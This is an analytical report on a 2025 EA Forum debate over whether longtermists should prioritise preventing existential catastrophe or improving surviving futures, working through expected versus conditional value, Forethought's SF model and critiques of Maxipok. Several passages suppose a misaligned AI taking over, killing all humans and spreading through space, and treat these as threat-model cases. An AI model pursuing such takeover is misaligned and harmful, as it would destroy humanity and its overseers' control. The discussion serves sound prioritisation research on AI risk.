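# Conditional and expected value in choosing between preventing existential catastrophe and improving the future

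## The question and the ideas it depends on

People who want the long-term future to go well can try to prevent events that would permanently end humanity's prospects, such as an engineered pandemic that kills everyone or a takeover by hostile AI. Or they can try to improve the futures in which humanity avoids such events, because they think a civilisation could last for billions of years and still make poor use of them. Longtermists, who give the distant future heavy weight when deciding what to do now, have so far put much more effort into prevention. In *Introducing Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) argues that improvement is roughly as high a priority.

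In March 2025 the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists (people who try to use evidence and reason to do as much good as they can), devoted a week to the choice between preventing existential catastrophe and improving the future. The week included a written discussion, *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), which was open to five invited guests and any Forum user who wanted to join. The day before the discussion began, David Manheim, who was not one of the guests, asked how much of the argument for working towards positive futures rests on conditional value, as opposed to expected value.

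Manheim suggested several reasons why a person might choose to work on positive futures. One is that powerful AI may be easy to build and hard to make safe. Worlds where that is true would be lost whatever anyone does, so effort should go to the worlds that could still turn out well. Another is that safety may already be likely, either because current efforts will succeed (Manheim asked which ones) or because alignment happens by default. Alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He also mentioned that someone might think superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people at practically every intellectual task, is impossible or unlikely.

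These two routes lead to the same recommendation but agree on little else. A person who sets aside the worlds where alignment is hard may think humanity's chances are terrible, while a person who trusts alignment by default thinks they are good. Evidence that alignment is harder than expected strengthens the first route and weakens the second. An advocate who switched between them as the evidence changed could never lose the argument, so it seems worth asking which one the case depends on.

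Nobody who replied to Manheim discussed the possibility that superintelligence never comes. If it never came, there would be no threat of AI takeover, but much of the agenda for improving the future would disappear too. MacAskill's list of promising areas includes giving advanced AI good values, deciding what rights digital beings should have, and keeping small groups of people from concentrating power, and most of the list presupposes very capable AI.

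### Expected value and conditional value

Suppose the future will be worth 100 if humanity survives and 0 if it doesn't, and suppose the chance of survival is 20%. (The numbers in this example are invented.) To get the conditional value given survival, set aside every outcome in which humanity dies and average over what remains, which gives 100. To get the expected value, keep all the outcomes and weight each by its probability:

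0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 0 = 20

Raising the chance of survival from 20% to 30% increases the expected value to 30 and leaves the conditional value at 100. Improving the surviving future instead increases the conditional value from 100 to 120, but the expected value only to 24. The first option is therefore better by expected value and the second by conditional value, even though both comparisons use the same facts.

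A conditional value also depends on the condition chosen, and different conditions are easy to confuse. "Given that we survive" includes only outcomes in which humanity survives. "Given that alignment is not hopeless" includes all worlds where people could solve the problem, even some where they don't and humanity dies. Manheim's argument about lost worlds uses the second condition, so a person who accepts it may still have plenty of survival work to do in the remaining worlds.

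### Existential catastrophe and existential security

In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) gives the standard definition of existential risks as risks that threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". These include the risks of extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which humanity could never recover, and a permanent dystopia. A disaster must be permanent to qualify, so a new dark age that eventually ended would not count, however terrible it was. An existential catastrophe is therefore an event that permanently destroys nearly all the value the future could have had.

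Manheim's question set positive futures against existential security, which is also Ord's term. *What is existential security?* (MichaelA, 2020) collects the passages in which Ord explains it as a state where existential risk "is low and stays low". The requirement that risk stay low is demanding. If risk held steady at 1% per century, catastrophe would eventually be practically certain, and humanity would last another hundred centuries on average, which Ord reckons is only 5% of the time our species has already survived. If the risk instead fell by a tenth each century (1%, then 0.9%, then 0.81%, and so on), the risks would add up to about 10% in total, so the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would be a little over 90%, no matter how many centuries passed.

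MichaelA points out that a constant risk could also be safe enough if it were tiny, because security depends on the total risk across all time. For example, a risk of one in 100 trillion per year comes to about 1% over a trillion years.

Ord therefore divides the work into preserving humanity's potential, by getting humanity out of immediate danger, and protecting that potential, by building lasting safeguards. Much of the later debate deals only with the immediate danger.

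### Surviving and flourishing

MacAskill calls the two ways of helping Surviving and Flourishing. Surviving means making sure humanity avoids near-term catastrophes such as extinction or permanent disempowerment, and Flourishing means improving the quality of the future if humanity avoids them. *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a technical supplement from Forethought, the research group where MacAskill works, defines a quantity for each. S is the probability of getting through this century without an existential catastrophe. F is the expected value of the future given survival, as a share of the value of the best feasible future. F is therefore a conditional value, and in the "SF model" Forethought multiplies it by S to approximate the expected value of the whole future.

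Both quantities need a scale. Forethought sets zero at the extinction of all Earth-originating life and 100% at the outcome each person puts at the 99.99th centile of their own probability distribution over how good the future might be. A catastrophe is anything that, by 2100, essentially guarantees a future within 0.1 percentage points of zero.

Failures to survive include futures with values in a narrow band around zero, so that AI takeover falls into the category, as it usually has in discussions of existential risk. If the category included only futures of exactly zero value, most of what longtermists now do would count as work on flourishing, because on many moral views a world run by misaligned AI is very unlikely to be worth exactly nothing.

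I don't think any threshold can settle every case. One hard case is a pleasant but unambitious civilisation that lasts for billions of years at 10% of the best feasible value, with no prospect of change. A reader of Ord could fairly say that its potential is gone, but on Forethought's definition it has survived, with little flourishing.

The other case comes from Tyler John, an AI researcher and grantmaker who was a guest in Tremlett's symposium. John guessed that a spacefaring civilisation descended from ours would by default attain about 0.0001% of all possible value. If the best feasible future is anywhere near the best possible one, that is well inside the near-zero band, so a rich, populous, galaxy-spanning civilisation would technically count as an existential catastrophe. John treats it as a future in which we survive but waste nearly all possible value, and his classification makes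 more sense than applying the threshold literally.

Forethought's S also covers less than Ord's existential security. The SF model assumes that if humanity survives this century, nothing people do today changes its chance of surviving later ones. Ord would presumably object, since he thinks some present work, such as building institutions to manage existential risk, lowers the danger in many centuries at once. The model counts only the effects that work has before 2100.

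### Human extinction and total extinction

The Forum's debate used different wording again. *Announcing* (Tremlett, 2025) asked people to vote on whether it is better, on the margin, to work on "reducing the chance of our extinction" or on "increasing the value of futures where we survive". "On the margin" meant considering where the next talented person or funder with no fixed preference would do the most good. A footnote defined "our" as Earth-originating intelligent life, on the grounds that digital minds probably account for most of the value in expected futures.

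That footnote had large consequences, and MacAskill tried to prevent confusion in the symposium by distinguishing two kinds of extinction. Human extinction is the end of the human lineage, in which he included any descendant species, post-humans and uploaded human minds. Total extinction happens when no Earth-originating intelligent life remains. Humans could die out while AI systems built a civilisation, or while another animal slowly evolved the intelligence to build one (his example was *Gorilla sapiens*).

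How much the gorilla case matters depends on how likely technologically capable intelligence is to evolve again if humans die out. MacAskill thought this more likely than not after, say, a pandemic that killed every human, though he wouldn't go above 90%. Andreas Mogensen, another philosopher among the guests, was more doubtful because he found it plausible that evolution rarely produces a culture that accumulates technology as ours does. If Mogensen is right, a pandemic that killed every human would come close to total extinction.

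The distinction matters even more for AI. If a misaligned AI killed every human and then spread through space, Earth-originating intelligence would have survived, so this would not be extinction under the debate's wording. Preventing the takeover would therefore count as raising the value of a future in which "we" survive. MacAskill concluded that most work on AI safety and alignment fell on the side of improving the future, which is nearly the opposite of how its practitioners usually describe it. The announcement also put permanent dictatorship and other irreversibly bad futures on that side, although Ord's definition of existential risk covers them.

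MacAskill suggested that people argue instead about which of four activities is most important. The table classifies each activity first under the debate's wording, and then under a definition of survival as avoiding an existential catastrophe.

| Activity | What it involves | Under the debate's wording | If survival means avoiding existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A future at all | Ensuring that some Earth-originating intelligent life continues | Reducing extinction | Survival work |
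| Better human futures | Improving the futures that humans control | Improving the future | Flourishing work |
| Better AI futures | Improving the futures that AI systems control | Improving the future | Mostly flourishing work |
| More human futures | Making it likelier that humans keep control | Improving the future | Survival work, if AI control would leave almost no value |

Some of the entries depend on what an AI civilisation would be worth, and the guests disagreed widely about that. MacAskill thought there was at least an 80% chance that many AIs would be conscious if AI took over. Greg Colbourn, a donor who campaigns for a global moratorium on superintelligence, expected a single AI with no consciousness and no values that humans share. Tremlett tried to reduce the disagreement by ruling that a world of many non-conscious AI systems and no humans counted as extinction, but that a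 world of conscious AI systems living good lives did not, even if they had killed everyone.

The ruling made the answer to the debate question depend on the philosophy of mind. Fin Moorhouse, who wrote parts of the *Better Futures* series with MacAskill, thought extinction, as defined, was much less than 1% likely this century, because he could hardly imagine an AI catastrophe that left no AI behind. Colbourn put the probability at about 90% without a moratorium. The gap comes partly from their disagreement about how dangerous AI is and partly from Colbourn's refusal to count AI successors as life that matters.

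The same problem affected the votes. In the week's *Discussion Thread*, one participant said that AI risk deserved the most attention but voted against prioritising extinction, because he counted nearly all AI risk work as improving the future. Another noticed that the footnote excluded an AI takeover that killed all biological humans, decided to ignore the footnote, and voted fairly strongly in favour. The week's tally therefore isn't a reliable measure of how people rank AI safety against other things. One commenter disliked having judgements about moral value built into the question and proposed a cleaner split between having a future at all or more human futures, and having better human futures or better AI futures.

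The rest of this report uses a split close to that one. Surviving means avoiding an existential catastrophe this century, whether or not the catastrophe involves extinction. Preventing a misaligned AI takeover therefore counts as survival work, except on views where the AI civilisation would have substantial value of its own, in which case it counts as improving the future. Human extinction counts as a failure to survive when nothing of comparable worth would follow it.

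Forethought treats a stranger case similarly. If aliens would otherwise have put our region of space to good use, an AI that filled it with worthless structures would make the universe worse, so the outcome's value would be well below zero instead of close to it. Read literally, Forethought's definition would then count humanity as having "survived", and stopping the AI would count as flourishing work. Forethought rejects that reading because it does not want to strengthen the case for flourishing work by relabelling the prevention of AI takeover.

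## The case from expected value

Tyler John was the only invited guest in Tremlett's symposium who answered Manheim's question directly, and he said the case rests on expected value. John thinks people can do a lot to make AI safer, through governance if nothing else, and he spends most of his time on it. He still thinks improving the future matters more in expectation, because he expects the default future to fall far short of the best possible one.

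An argument like John's requires only that humanity's expected loss from surviving and doing badly be greater than its expected loss from not surviving. We can make that comparison without setting aside the worlds where AI kills everybody.

Many longtermists would find that hard to believe. *Focusing on Flourishing Even When Survival is Unlikely*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, explains why. They would argue that the future is hugely valuable if we survive this century and worth almost nothing if we don't, so a project's value should be roughly proportional to how much it raises the chance of survival. But this doesn't follow, because projects can also differ in how much they change the value of the future if we survive.

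### How the SF model works

Forethought starts with a formula that is true by definition. The expected value of the future equals

P(we survive this century) × (value if we do) + P(we don't) × (value if we don't)

A future after an existential catastrophe is worth almost nothing, so the second term can be ignored. The first term still includes futures in which humanity survives this century but dies out in a later one. Forethought also leaves these out, because longtermists think nearly all value lies in the very distant future, and a civilisation that ends early on that timescale gets little of it.

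Three factors remain: the chance of surviving this century, the chance of then surviving for something like the next billion years, and the expected value of the future if both happen. Forethought assumes that nobody today can change the middle factor. Multiplying every option by the same constant doesn't alter which option is best, so the middle factor can go as well:

value of the future ≈ S × F

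F is conditional on survival, but multiplying it by S accounts for the worlds where we don't survive. If the chance of survival halves, any given improvement in F is worth half as much.

The model leaves out everything before 2100, including billions of deaths in a catastrophe. MacAskill accepts that special obligations to people alive now generally favour survival work, but his series is about long-term consequences. The model also treats all futures after a catastrophe as equally worthless, so it assigns no value to slightly improving a nearly worthless AI-controlled future. Finally, it assumes that F is positive. Anyone who expects surviving futures to contain more bad than good would want to raise F but would have no reason to raise S.

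### Comparing the size of the two problems

Suppose people solved the problem of survival completely, so that S rose to 1. The value of the future would go from S × F to F, a gain of F(1 − S). If they instead solved the problem of flourishing, F would rise to 1 and the gain would be S(1 − F). Dividing the second gain by the first gives

S(1 − F) ÷ F(1 − S) = [S ÷ (1 − S)] ÷ [F ÷ (1 − F)]

which is the odds of S divided by the odds of F. (F isn't a probability, but the formula treats it like one.) The table applies this to the values that MacAskill and Forethought use.

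| S | F | Gain from solving flourishing | Gain from solving survival | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.325 | 0.175 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.02 | 36 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.9025 | 0.0025 | 361 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.9801 | 0.0001 | 9,801 |

The second row is close to MacAskill's view. With those numbers, raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating existential risk, since 0.8 × 12.5% is 10%. Forethought thinks the true ratio is on the order of 100.

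The ratio is above 1 whenever S is greater than F. MacAskill's examples all have a fairly high S, but the formula works equally well when S is low. With F held at 10%, the ratio is 9 if the chance of survival is 50%, and 2.25 if it is 20%. At 10% the two problems are the same size, and at 5% survival is about twice as big. So this case gets weaker as the risk of catastrophe rises. An advocate who becomes more pessimistic about alignment should move some way towards survival work, whereas someone who relies on conditional value would move away from it.

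These ratios compare complete solutions, which no one proposes, but they are the same for removing 1% of each shortfall, the measure Forethought prefers. Comparing a one-percentage-point increase in S with the same increase in F instead gives a ratio of S ÷ F, which is 8 in MacAskill's case rather than 36. Which measure is more relevant depends on what a year's work achieves, which is discussed later.

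F is an average. In *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026), the pen name of a blogger who works for Forethought, gives an example in which extinction has a 10% chance, a tenth of surviving futures are near the best, and the rest are only 1% as good. F is then about 11%, and nearly all of it comes from the near-best tenth. He estimates that the extinction risk reduces expected value as much as a fall of 1.9% in the chance of a near-best future would, but the same inputs give a fall of about 1.2 percentage points, which makes his case slightly stronger.

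### The worlds that need saving

So far S and F have been independent, but the worlds most likely to need saving may also be the worst run. Forethought illustrates this with two equally likely states. In the well-run state, F is 19% and the risk of catastrophe is 2%. In the badly run state, F is 1% and the risk is 38%. The averages are still 10% and 20%. But if people learn that a catastrophe would have happened without their efforts, the chance that they live in the badly run state is 0.38 ÷ (0.38 + 0.02), or 95%. On average, the future they saved is then worth 1.9% of the best future. Saving it did about a fifth as much good as they would have estimated from the 10% average.

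Forethought doesn't calculate how this changes the ratio. Removing all the risk in both states would gain 0.38% of the value of the best future, whereas perfecting the surviving futures would gain about 70%, so the ratio rises from 36 to roughly 185.

Forethought admits that this is debatable. Nobody knows how much capability a given amount of computation can produce. If it can produce a lot, AI will probably advance faster and be more dangerous, but the same computation could also produce more value in the end. The worlds at greatest risk would then also have the most potential value. Forethought finds the first argument stronger, mainly because it isn't clear how strong these correlations are.

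The comparison also depends on whether aliens would settle our region of space if nobody from Earth did, which Forethought thinks is about as likely as not. If aliens would have used those resources as well as we would, part of what humanity achieves there merely replaces what they would have achieved. Suppose aliens would in expectation have used half of the resources that we would have, and that we and they would split whatever both could reach. A quarter of the expected value of our future is then no net gain to the universe. Forethought subtracts this amount from both the expected future and the best feasible one, so an F of 10% becomes 7.5 ÷ 97.5, or about 7.7%, and the ratio at 80% survival rises modestly, from 36 to 48. This adjustment assumes that aliens would use space about as well as we would, and John sees no reason to count on people he can't influence.

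### John's numbers

John's estimate of F, 0.0001%, is far lower than MacAskill's. He expects our descendants to settle the whole universe and use nearly all of its energy, mostly on copies of human minds or on digital slaves that help them learn and achieve things. His estimate is so low because he considers these very inefficient ways of producing moral value. On that figure, raising the probability of using 1% of the universe ideally by one percentage point would be worth 100 times as much as avoiding extinction (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, against 0.000001). John warned that he had no very well-grounded explanation for the numbers.

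MacAskill asked whether John really thought that people who shared his values would control a millionth of future resources or less. In case John meant that almost nobody had exactly his values, MacAskill challenged him with a hypothetical. If MacAskill were emperor of the galaxy and about to fill it with whatever he thought best, would John prefer a gamble with a 99.9% chance of extinction and a 0.1% chance of filling the galaxy himself? John replied that at most a handful of people share his exact values, and he did not reject the gamble.

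MacAskill also doubted that anyone could keep F so low after allowing for the chance of being wrong, and he seems to be right. In reply, John put the odds at 1 in 30 that well-informed people who care only about the balance of pleasure over suffering would all end up wanting much the same thing, and he supposed that 1 in 20 of the elite would come to think that way. Multiplying these gives one six-hundredth of all resources, or about 0.17%, over a thousand times his original figure. He said he was making the numbers up, but the exercise left him a bit less pessimistic.

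The correction has little effect on his conclusion, because the ratio still strongly favors flourishing. At an 80% chance of survival, the ratio is about 4 million if F is 0.0001%, and about 2,400 if F is one six-hundredth and those resources produce their full value.

John also gave Greg Colbourn a toy model based on Colbourn's level of pessimism, with a 90% chance of doom. It assumes that the best attainable futures are 1,000 times as good as the default future in which humanity survives. By John's calculation, preventing extinction multiplies the expected value of the world by 10, while getting on track for the best future multiplies it by 100, even after allowing for the 90% chance of extinction. He concluded that Colbourn should put his resources into preventing extinction only if that was 10 times as tractable as getting on track for the best future.

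The second multiplier is wrong. Let the default surviving future be worth 1, so the world is now worth 0.1 in expectation. Preventing extinction raises this to 1, a gain of 0.9. Ensuring the best future given survival raises it to 100 (0.1 × 1,000), a gain of 99.9. The multipliers are therefore 10 and 1,000, and survival work would have to be about 111 times as tractable (99.9 ÷ 0.9) to match, which means John understated his own case by a factor of 11.

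The argument for flourishing weakens as risk rises. With an F of 0.1%, the ratio would be nearly 4,000 if the chance of survival were 80%, far higher than at 10%. Flourishing is still by far the larger problem at 90% doom, because a 10% chance of survival is a hundred times greater than F. At that level of risk, the two problems would be equal in size only if the best futures were 10 times as good as the default.

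Colbourn rejected the factor of 1,000 as arbitrary. He asked why preventing extinction now would mean losing that potential forever, which raises the question of whether improvement can wait. He also thought survival work met the threshold John had set, because the best futures require an aligned superintelligence and nobody has shown that aligning one is theoretically possible. However, he was responding to John's stated threshold of 10, which should have been 111.

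### Who else will work on it

Extra work on a big problem may achieve little if other people are already solving it. MacAskill thinks this also favours working on flourishing. He expects governments and the public to spend much more on preventing catastrophes as the evidence of danger grows, because most people don't want to die. He sees almost no latent demand for goals such as putting the resources outside our solar system to their best use. Bentham's Bulldog thinks only about ten people work specifically on making a near-best long-term future more likely, though many others help indirectly, for example by campaigning for justice.

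To show how much latent demand there is for survival, MacAskill used the "value of a statistical life", the figure of around $10 million that the US government uses to estimate how much its citizens will pay to reduce their risk of death. By that standard, Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion (about $3.4 trillion for a population of 340 million) for a 0.1-percentage-point reduction in the chance of a catastrophe that kills them all. MacAskill didn't expect anyone to spend that much.

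Christopher Clay, a Forum user, doubted that the figure reflected public sentiment. He thought it had more to do with governments wanting to avoid blame, and pointed out that they spend much more per life on air transport than on preventing disease. In *The Value of a Statistical Life is not a good metric*, he added that organisations use the figure inconsistently and only in specific circumstances. Tremlett, sceptical for a similar reason, called it a yardstick for choosing between investments. He observed that the US government would spend far more to free a few hostages from a foreign adversary, and probably far less on some cheap ways of saving lives. He thought it made little sense to extrapolate from such small trade-offs to extinction.

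Clay may be a little unfair about where the number comes from. *The Value of a Statistical Life*, another Forum post, explains that economists estimate such values by asking people what their safety is worth to them or by observing what they pay for it. But it also reports that survey respondents have trouble telling different levels of risk apart, which supports Tremlett. We can't use a number built from small changes in individual risk to work out what a country would pay to avoid its own destruction.

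MacAskill's argument doesn't need the trillion dollars. It needs only the claim that people care much more about staying alive than about how their descendants use distant galaxies, which neither Clay nor Tremlett denied. Forethought raises a more awkward problem for its own position, which is that latent demand may make survival work more tractable. If people would fund this work once they understood the danger, then informing them could achieve a lot with little effort, whereas persuading them to care about something new is hard.

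Cynically and with some oversimplification, John described attempts to change humanity's trajectory as long-term power grabs by people with particular values. Because power is one of the least neglected things in the world, he thought neglectedness favoured changes that wouldn't reallocate power until later, and so wouldn't compete with people who want it today.

Forethought guesses that flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than survival, and 10 to 100 times less tractable. Its main reason for thinking that tractability isn't even lower is the history of AI safety and biosecurity. MacAskill thought both fields were fairly hopeless a decade ago, before new research and organisations gave people something useful to do.

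Forethought also argues that tractability varies less than scale or neglectedness. Suppose each doubling of resources solves 10% of a typical problem. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, to solve the same 10%. A problem ten times more tractable would be nearly solved after a single doubling. Few problems are likely to be that extreme.

Forethought says that the differences in neglectedness and tractability approximately cancel out. If so, only the difference in scale remains, which would make flourishing about 100 times as high a priority as preventing existential catastrophe. Yet Forethought claims only that the two priorities are roughly comparable. MacAskill attributes this caution to his doubts about tractability, which he considers the best argument against his view. He evidently doesn't trust the result of multiplying the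 three factors, which seems sensible given how rough the estimates are.

### Maxipok and its critics

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a rule, Maxipok, that conflicts with this. Under Maxipok, people who want to do impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. In the terms of the SF model, they should raise S and ignore F.

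Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues against the rule with an example. Advanced bioweapons give small terrorist groups the power to kill everyone, and the risk of extinction this century is 1%. A strong world government would reduce the risk to zero, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural diversity, which would lower the value of civilisation at all future times by 5%. Without the government the future is worth 0.99 of its value given survival, and with it 0.95. Maxipok recommends the government anyway. (It would be the right choice if the risk were above 5%.)

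Forethought thinks the rule makes sense only under an assumption it calls Dichotomy, which is that whatever we do, the future will almost certainly be either nearly worthless or close to some very high level of value. If no outcomes fall in between, we can help only by making the good group of outcomes more likely and the bad group less likely. Bostrom himself wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely scenarios fall fairly sharply into two such groups.

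One argument for dichotomy is that any civilisation good enough to survive may gradually develop the best kind of society. Forethought replies that an immortal dictator could learn what is good and not care, or could avoid hearing the arguments. Another argument is that there may be a limit to how good a world can be, and that a decent civilisation would get close to it. But it is hard to believe in a similar limit on how bad things can get, so futures could still vary enormously in how bad they are.

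A stranger possibility is that the best use of resources is so much better than any other that the rest are worth almost nothing by comparison. Forethought is agnostic about this, but thinks Dichotomy would fail even if it were true, because different groups may divide up space. If some of them use their share ideally and others don't, the total value could be anywhere between nothing and the maximum. One commenter on the paper objected that with a vast number of groups, the differences would average out and most futures would be worth about the same, so the important thing might again be to survive until the division. That seems right if the groups' values are fixed in advance, but less so if people can still influence how many groups have good values.

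Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who had argued against a strong version of Maxipok, thought Forethought was attacking a particularly strong one. He granted that some of Bostrom's writing supports a strong reading, but he wasn't sure Bostrom would have accepted this one. Bostrom called Maxipok a rule of thumb at best. A rule of thumb can't be false, and a single failure isn't enough reason to drop it. Whether to keep it depends on how often it gives good answers compared with other rules, and Cotton-Barratt complained that Forethought hadn't argued that its own suggestions would do better. Another commenter saw a practical advantage in Maxipok, since rival governments may find it easier to agree not to end the world than to agree on which values should last forever.

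Cotton-Barratt also defended a weaker form of Dichotomy. He suspected that most of the things that could lock in and move us away from the best outcomes would leave us with less than 10% of the value we could otherwise have had, which would make them existential catastrophes. He allowed for exceptions, such as an even division of the universe between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that doesn't. If he is right, a permanent loss of 5%, as in the world government example, is unusual, and Maxipok already covers most of what Forethought wants people to work on.

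The weaker claim also affects the comparison of scale. In an invented case, the chance of survival, as Forethought defines it, is 80%. Nine in ten surviving futures lock in something poor and are worth 1% of the best, and the rest are worth 91%. F is then 10%, and flourishing is the bigger problem by a factor of 36. Cotton-Barratt would count the poor futures as catastrophes. The chance of avoiding catastrophe would then be 8%, the futures that avoid it would be worth 91%, and the same formula would make survival the bigger problem by more than 100 to 1. Only the classification of the poor futures has changed, and most of the possible gain still comes from preventing those lock-ins.

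## The case from conditional value

John's case keeps every world in the sum, including the ones where AI kills everybody. The lost-worlds argument, the other route Manheim described, leaves out the worlds where alignment is so hard that a year of research would achieve nothing. People who accept this argument plan as though they live in a world that can still go well, and try to improve it.

Manheim offered this as something a person might argue, and didn't endorse it. The closest argument in Tremlett's symposium came from John himself, in reply to Colbourn's doubt that anyone could align a superintelligence. John gave what he called an underrated argument for working on something other than alignment. He said alignment is either easy or hopeless, so work on it will be either unnecessary or unsuccessful. Alignment work makes sense only if we are in the middle, where a bit more effort can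 change the outcome before it's too late. Anyone who thinks this middle case is unlikely should conclude that alignment isn't very tractable.

This gives three kinds of world: hopeless worlds, where alignment fails whatever people do; easy worlds, where it succeeds by default; and middle worlds, where the outcome depends on what people do.

John's argument is more careful than the one Manheim described. It concerns tractability, which anyone calculating expected value has to consider, and it applies only if there are few middle worlds, the ones where effort is useful. John didn't say how few he thinks there are. He said there was a "large minority chance" that people would align a superintelligence this century, but that could mean many easy worlds or many middle ones.

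"Easy" is also ambiguous. Manheim distinguished worlds where alignment happens by default from worlds where safety is likely because current efforts will succeed. The difference hardly matters for one additional researcher, but it matters a lot for the field as a whole. If everyone persuaded by John's argument left, some worlds where current efforts would have been enough would no longer be easy.

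### When it is sound to set worlds aside

A student choosing between revising algebra and revising geometry can ignore the chance that the school will cancel the exam, because neither kind of revision would help if it did. That chance does matter if the student is choosing between revising and going to a party, because the party is fun whether or not the exam goes ahead.

The same reasoning works for worlds. Let pᵢ be the probability of world i, and let Vᵢ(A) be the value of the future in that world if we choose option A. The difference in expected value between options A and B is

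Σ pᵢ × [Vᵢ(A) − Vᵢ(B)]

In a world where both options lead to the same value, the difference between them is zero, so dropping that world doesn't change the sum. If we rescale the remaining probabilities to add to 1, we divide every difference in expected value by the same number. The options stay in the same order, and one that gained 12 times as much as another still does.

Setting aside some possible worlds when comparing options works only if three conditions hold. Every option must make no difference in those worlds, the same worlds must be set aside for every option, and no option may change how likely those worlds are.

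Conditioning on survival breaks the last rule, because survival work aims to change the chance of survival. That is why raising this chance from 20% to 30% appeared to achieve nothing when we looked only at the future in which humanity survives. Conditioning on alignment not being hopeless is safer, provided that "hopeless" describes how hard the problem is and not how much time people have to solve it. If it depended on time, a slowdown in AI development could turn some hopeless worlds into middle ones, since a problem that nobody could solve in three years might be solvable in 30.

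The lost-worlds argument can therefore simplify a calculation of expected value, but setting aside hopeless worlds correctly leads to the same choice as keeping them. If a case for positive futures works only when those worlds are left out, it contains a mistake.

Michael St Jules, an independent researcher and a guest at the symposium, comes close to caring about conditional value for moral reasons instead. He doesn't think ensuring that future people exist makes things better, but if they will exist, he wants their lives to go well. On his view, preventing extinction saves the billions of people who would die in it, whereas improving the future could help an astronomical number of descendants. He concluded that it seems better to prioritise those descendants, conditional on our survival.

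MacAskill objected that nearly everything we do changes which people will exist, so improving the future doesn't benefit any particular future person either. St Jules mostly accepted this for strict versions of the view, but pointed to wider versions. On these, adding a person with a good life is better than adding a different person with a worse one, even though adding either is no better than adding nobody.

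St Jules's unusual view of which outcomes are good gives him a reason to put a low value on survival work, but he is still using expected value, so he has to account for the probability of survival. Improving the lives of our descendants helps nobody if there are no descendants, so halving the chance of survival halves the expected benefit.

### A model with three kinds of world

It is easier to see what hopeless worlds do to the comparison with some numbers, which are invented. Suppose hopeless worlds have a probability of 0.5, middle worlds 0.3 and easy worlds 0.2. The chance of survival is 0 in hopeless worlds, 0.5 in middle worlds and 1 in easy worlds, so the overall chance is

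0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.35

Let F be 0.1 in every world where humanity survives. Now compare a project that raises survival in middle worlds by one percentage point with a project that raises F by one percentage point. Survival work can't help in the hopeless worlds and isn't needed in the easy ones, so it gains

0.3 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0003

of the value of the best feasible future. Flourishing work pays off wherever humanity survives, so it gains

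0.35 × 0.01 = 0.0035

which is about 12 times as much.

The table shows what happens when the probabilities change.

| Change | Hopeless | Middle | Easy | Overall survival | Gain from survival work | Gain from flourishing work | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 35% | 0.0003 | 0.0035 | 12 |
| More hopeless worlds, the others shrinking in proportion | 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 14% | 0.00012 | 0.0014 | 12 |
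| Easy worlds become hopeless | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 15% | 0.0003 | 0.0015 | 5 |
| Two-thirds of middle worlds become hopeless | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 25% | 0.0001 | 0.0025 | 25 |
| All middle worlds become hopeless | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 20% | 0 | 0.002 | None |

The lost-worlds argument is based on the correct premise that alignment research is wasted in a hopeless world, where everyone dies, but it leaves out that flourishing work, such as planning how to govern the galaxies, is wasted there too. Raising the probability of hopeless worlds from 0.5 to 0.8 therefore makes both projects 60% less valuable and leaves the ratio of their values at 12.

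The general formula for the ratio is

(survival chance in middle worlds + easy ÷ middle) ÷ F

where "easy" and "middle" are the probabilities of those worlds. The probability of hopeless worlds doesn't appear in it. What matters is how many easy worlds there are for each middle one, because easy worlds benefit only from flourishing work, whereas middle worlds can benefit from both.

So a high chance of doom doesn't by itself favour either side. The probability of hopeless worlds is 0.7 in both the third and fourth rows of the table, but the ratio is 5 in one and 25 in the other. Knowing the overall chance of survival wouldn't settle the question either. A 35% chance could come from easy worlds with a probability of 0.35 and hopeless worlds for the rest, and then survival work would gain nothing. It could also come from middle worlds with a probability of 0.7, half of which survive, and no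 easy worlds. Survival work would then gain 0.0007, and the ratio would be 5. Two people who both put the chance of doom at 65% could therefore reasonably disagree about whether anyone should work on alignment.

John's argument corresponds to the last row. If there are no middle worlds, survival work on alignment gains nothing and flourishing work is the better choice by default. But if middle worlds had a probability of even 0.05, an effort that raised survival in them by 10 points would gain 0.0005, more than the survival project in the starting case. John is right that alignment is less tractable when middle worlds are unlikely, but we also need to know how much an effort would achieve in those worlds. The same objection may apply to flourishing work if people's values will turn out well or badly whatever anyone does now.

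The model favours flourishing in every row partly because I chose an F of 0.1. With an F of 0.5, the starting ratio would be 2.3. The model also assumes that a percentage point of survival is as hard to gain as a percentage point of F, which may not be true.

In the second row, survival falls from 35% to 14% but the ratio stays the same, because hopeless worlds replace the others in proportion. The same survival project then saves fewer worlds, which exactly offsets the drop in what flourishing work is worth. If the project instead raised the overall chance of survival by a full point, the ratio would be S ÷ F, which falls from 3.5 to 1.4. This matches the previous section's finding that the case from expected value gets weaker as the risk of catastrophe rises. But to raise overall survival by a full point, the project would have to raise survival in middle worlds by 3.3 points in the starting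 case and by 8.3 points in the second row. An advocate who becomes more pessimistic should therefore move towards survival work if easy worlds are rarer than expected, but towards flourishing work if middle worlds are.

One kind of improvement would be worth more if hopeless worlds were more likely. MacAskill mentioned trying to ensure that a misaligned AI produces a somewhat better future than it otherwise would, even if it kills us all. The SF model gives that work no value. Suppose instead that it could add 0.05% of the value of the best feasible future in the hopeless worlds. In the starting case this would gain 0.5 × 0.0005, or 0.00025, slightly less than survival work. If the probability of a hopeless world were 0.8, it would gain 0.0004, more than three times as much as survival work. A person who is nearly certain that AI will take over therefore has a reason to work on better AI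 futures, if anything can be done about them, but not a reason to work on the better human futures that most advocates of flourishing have in mind.

### Unlikely is not hopeless

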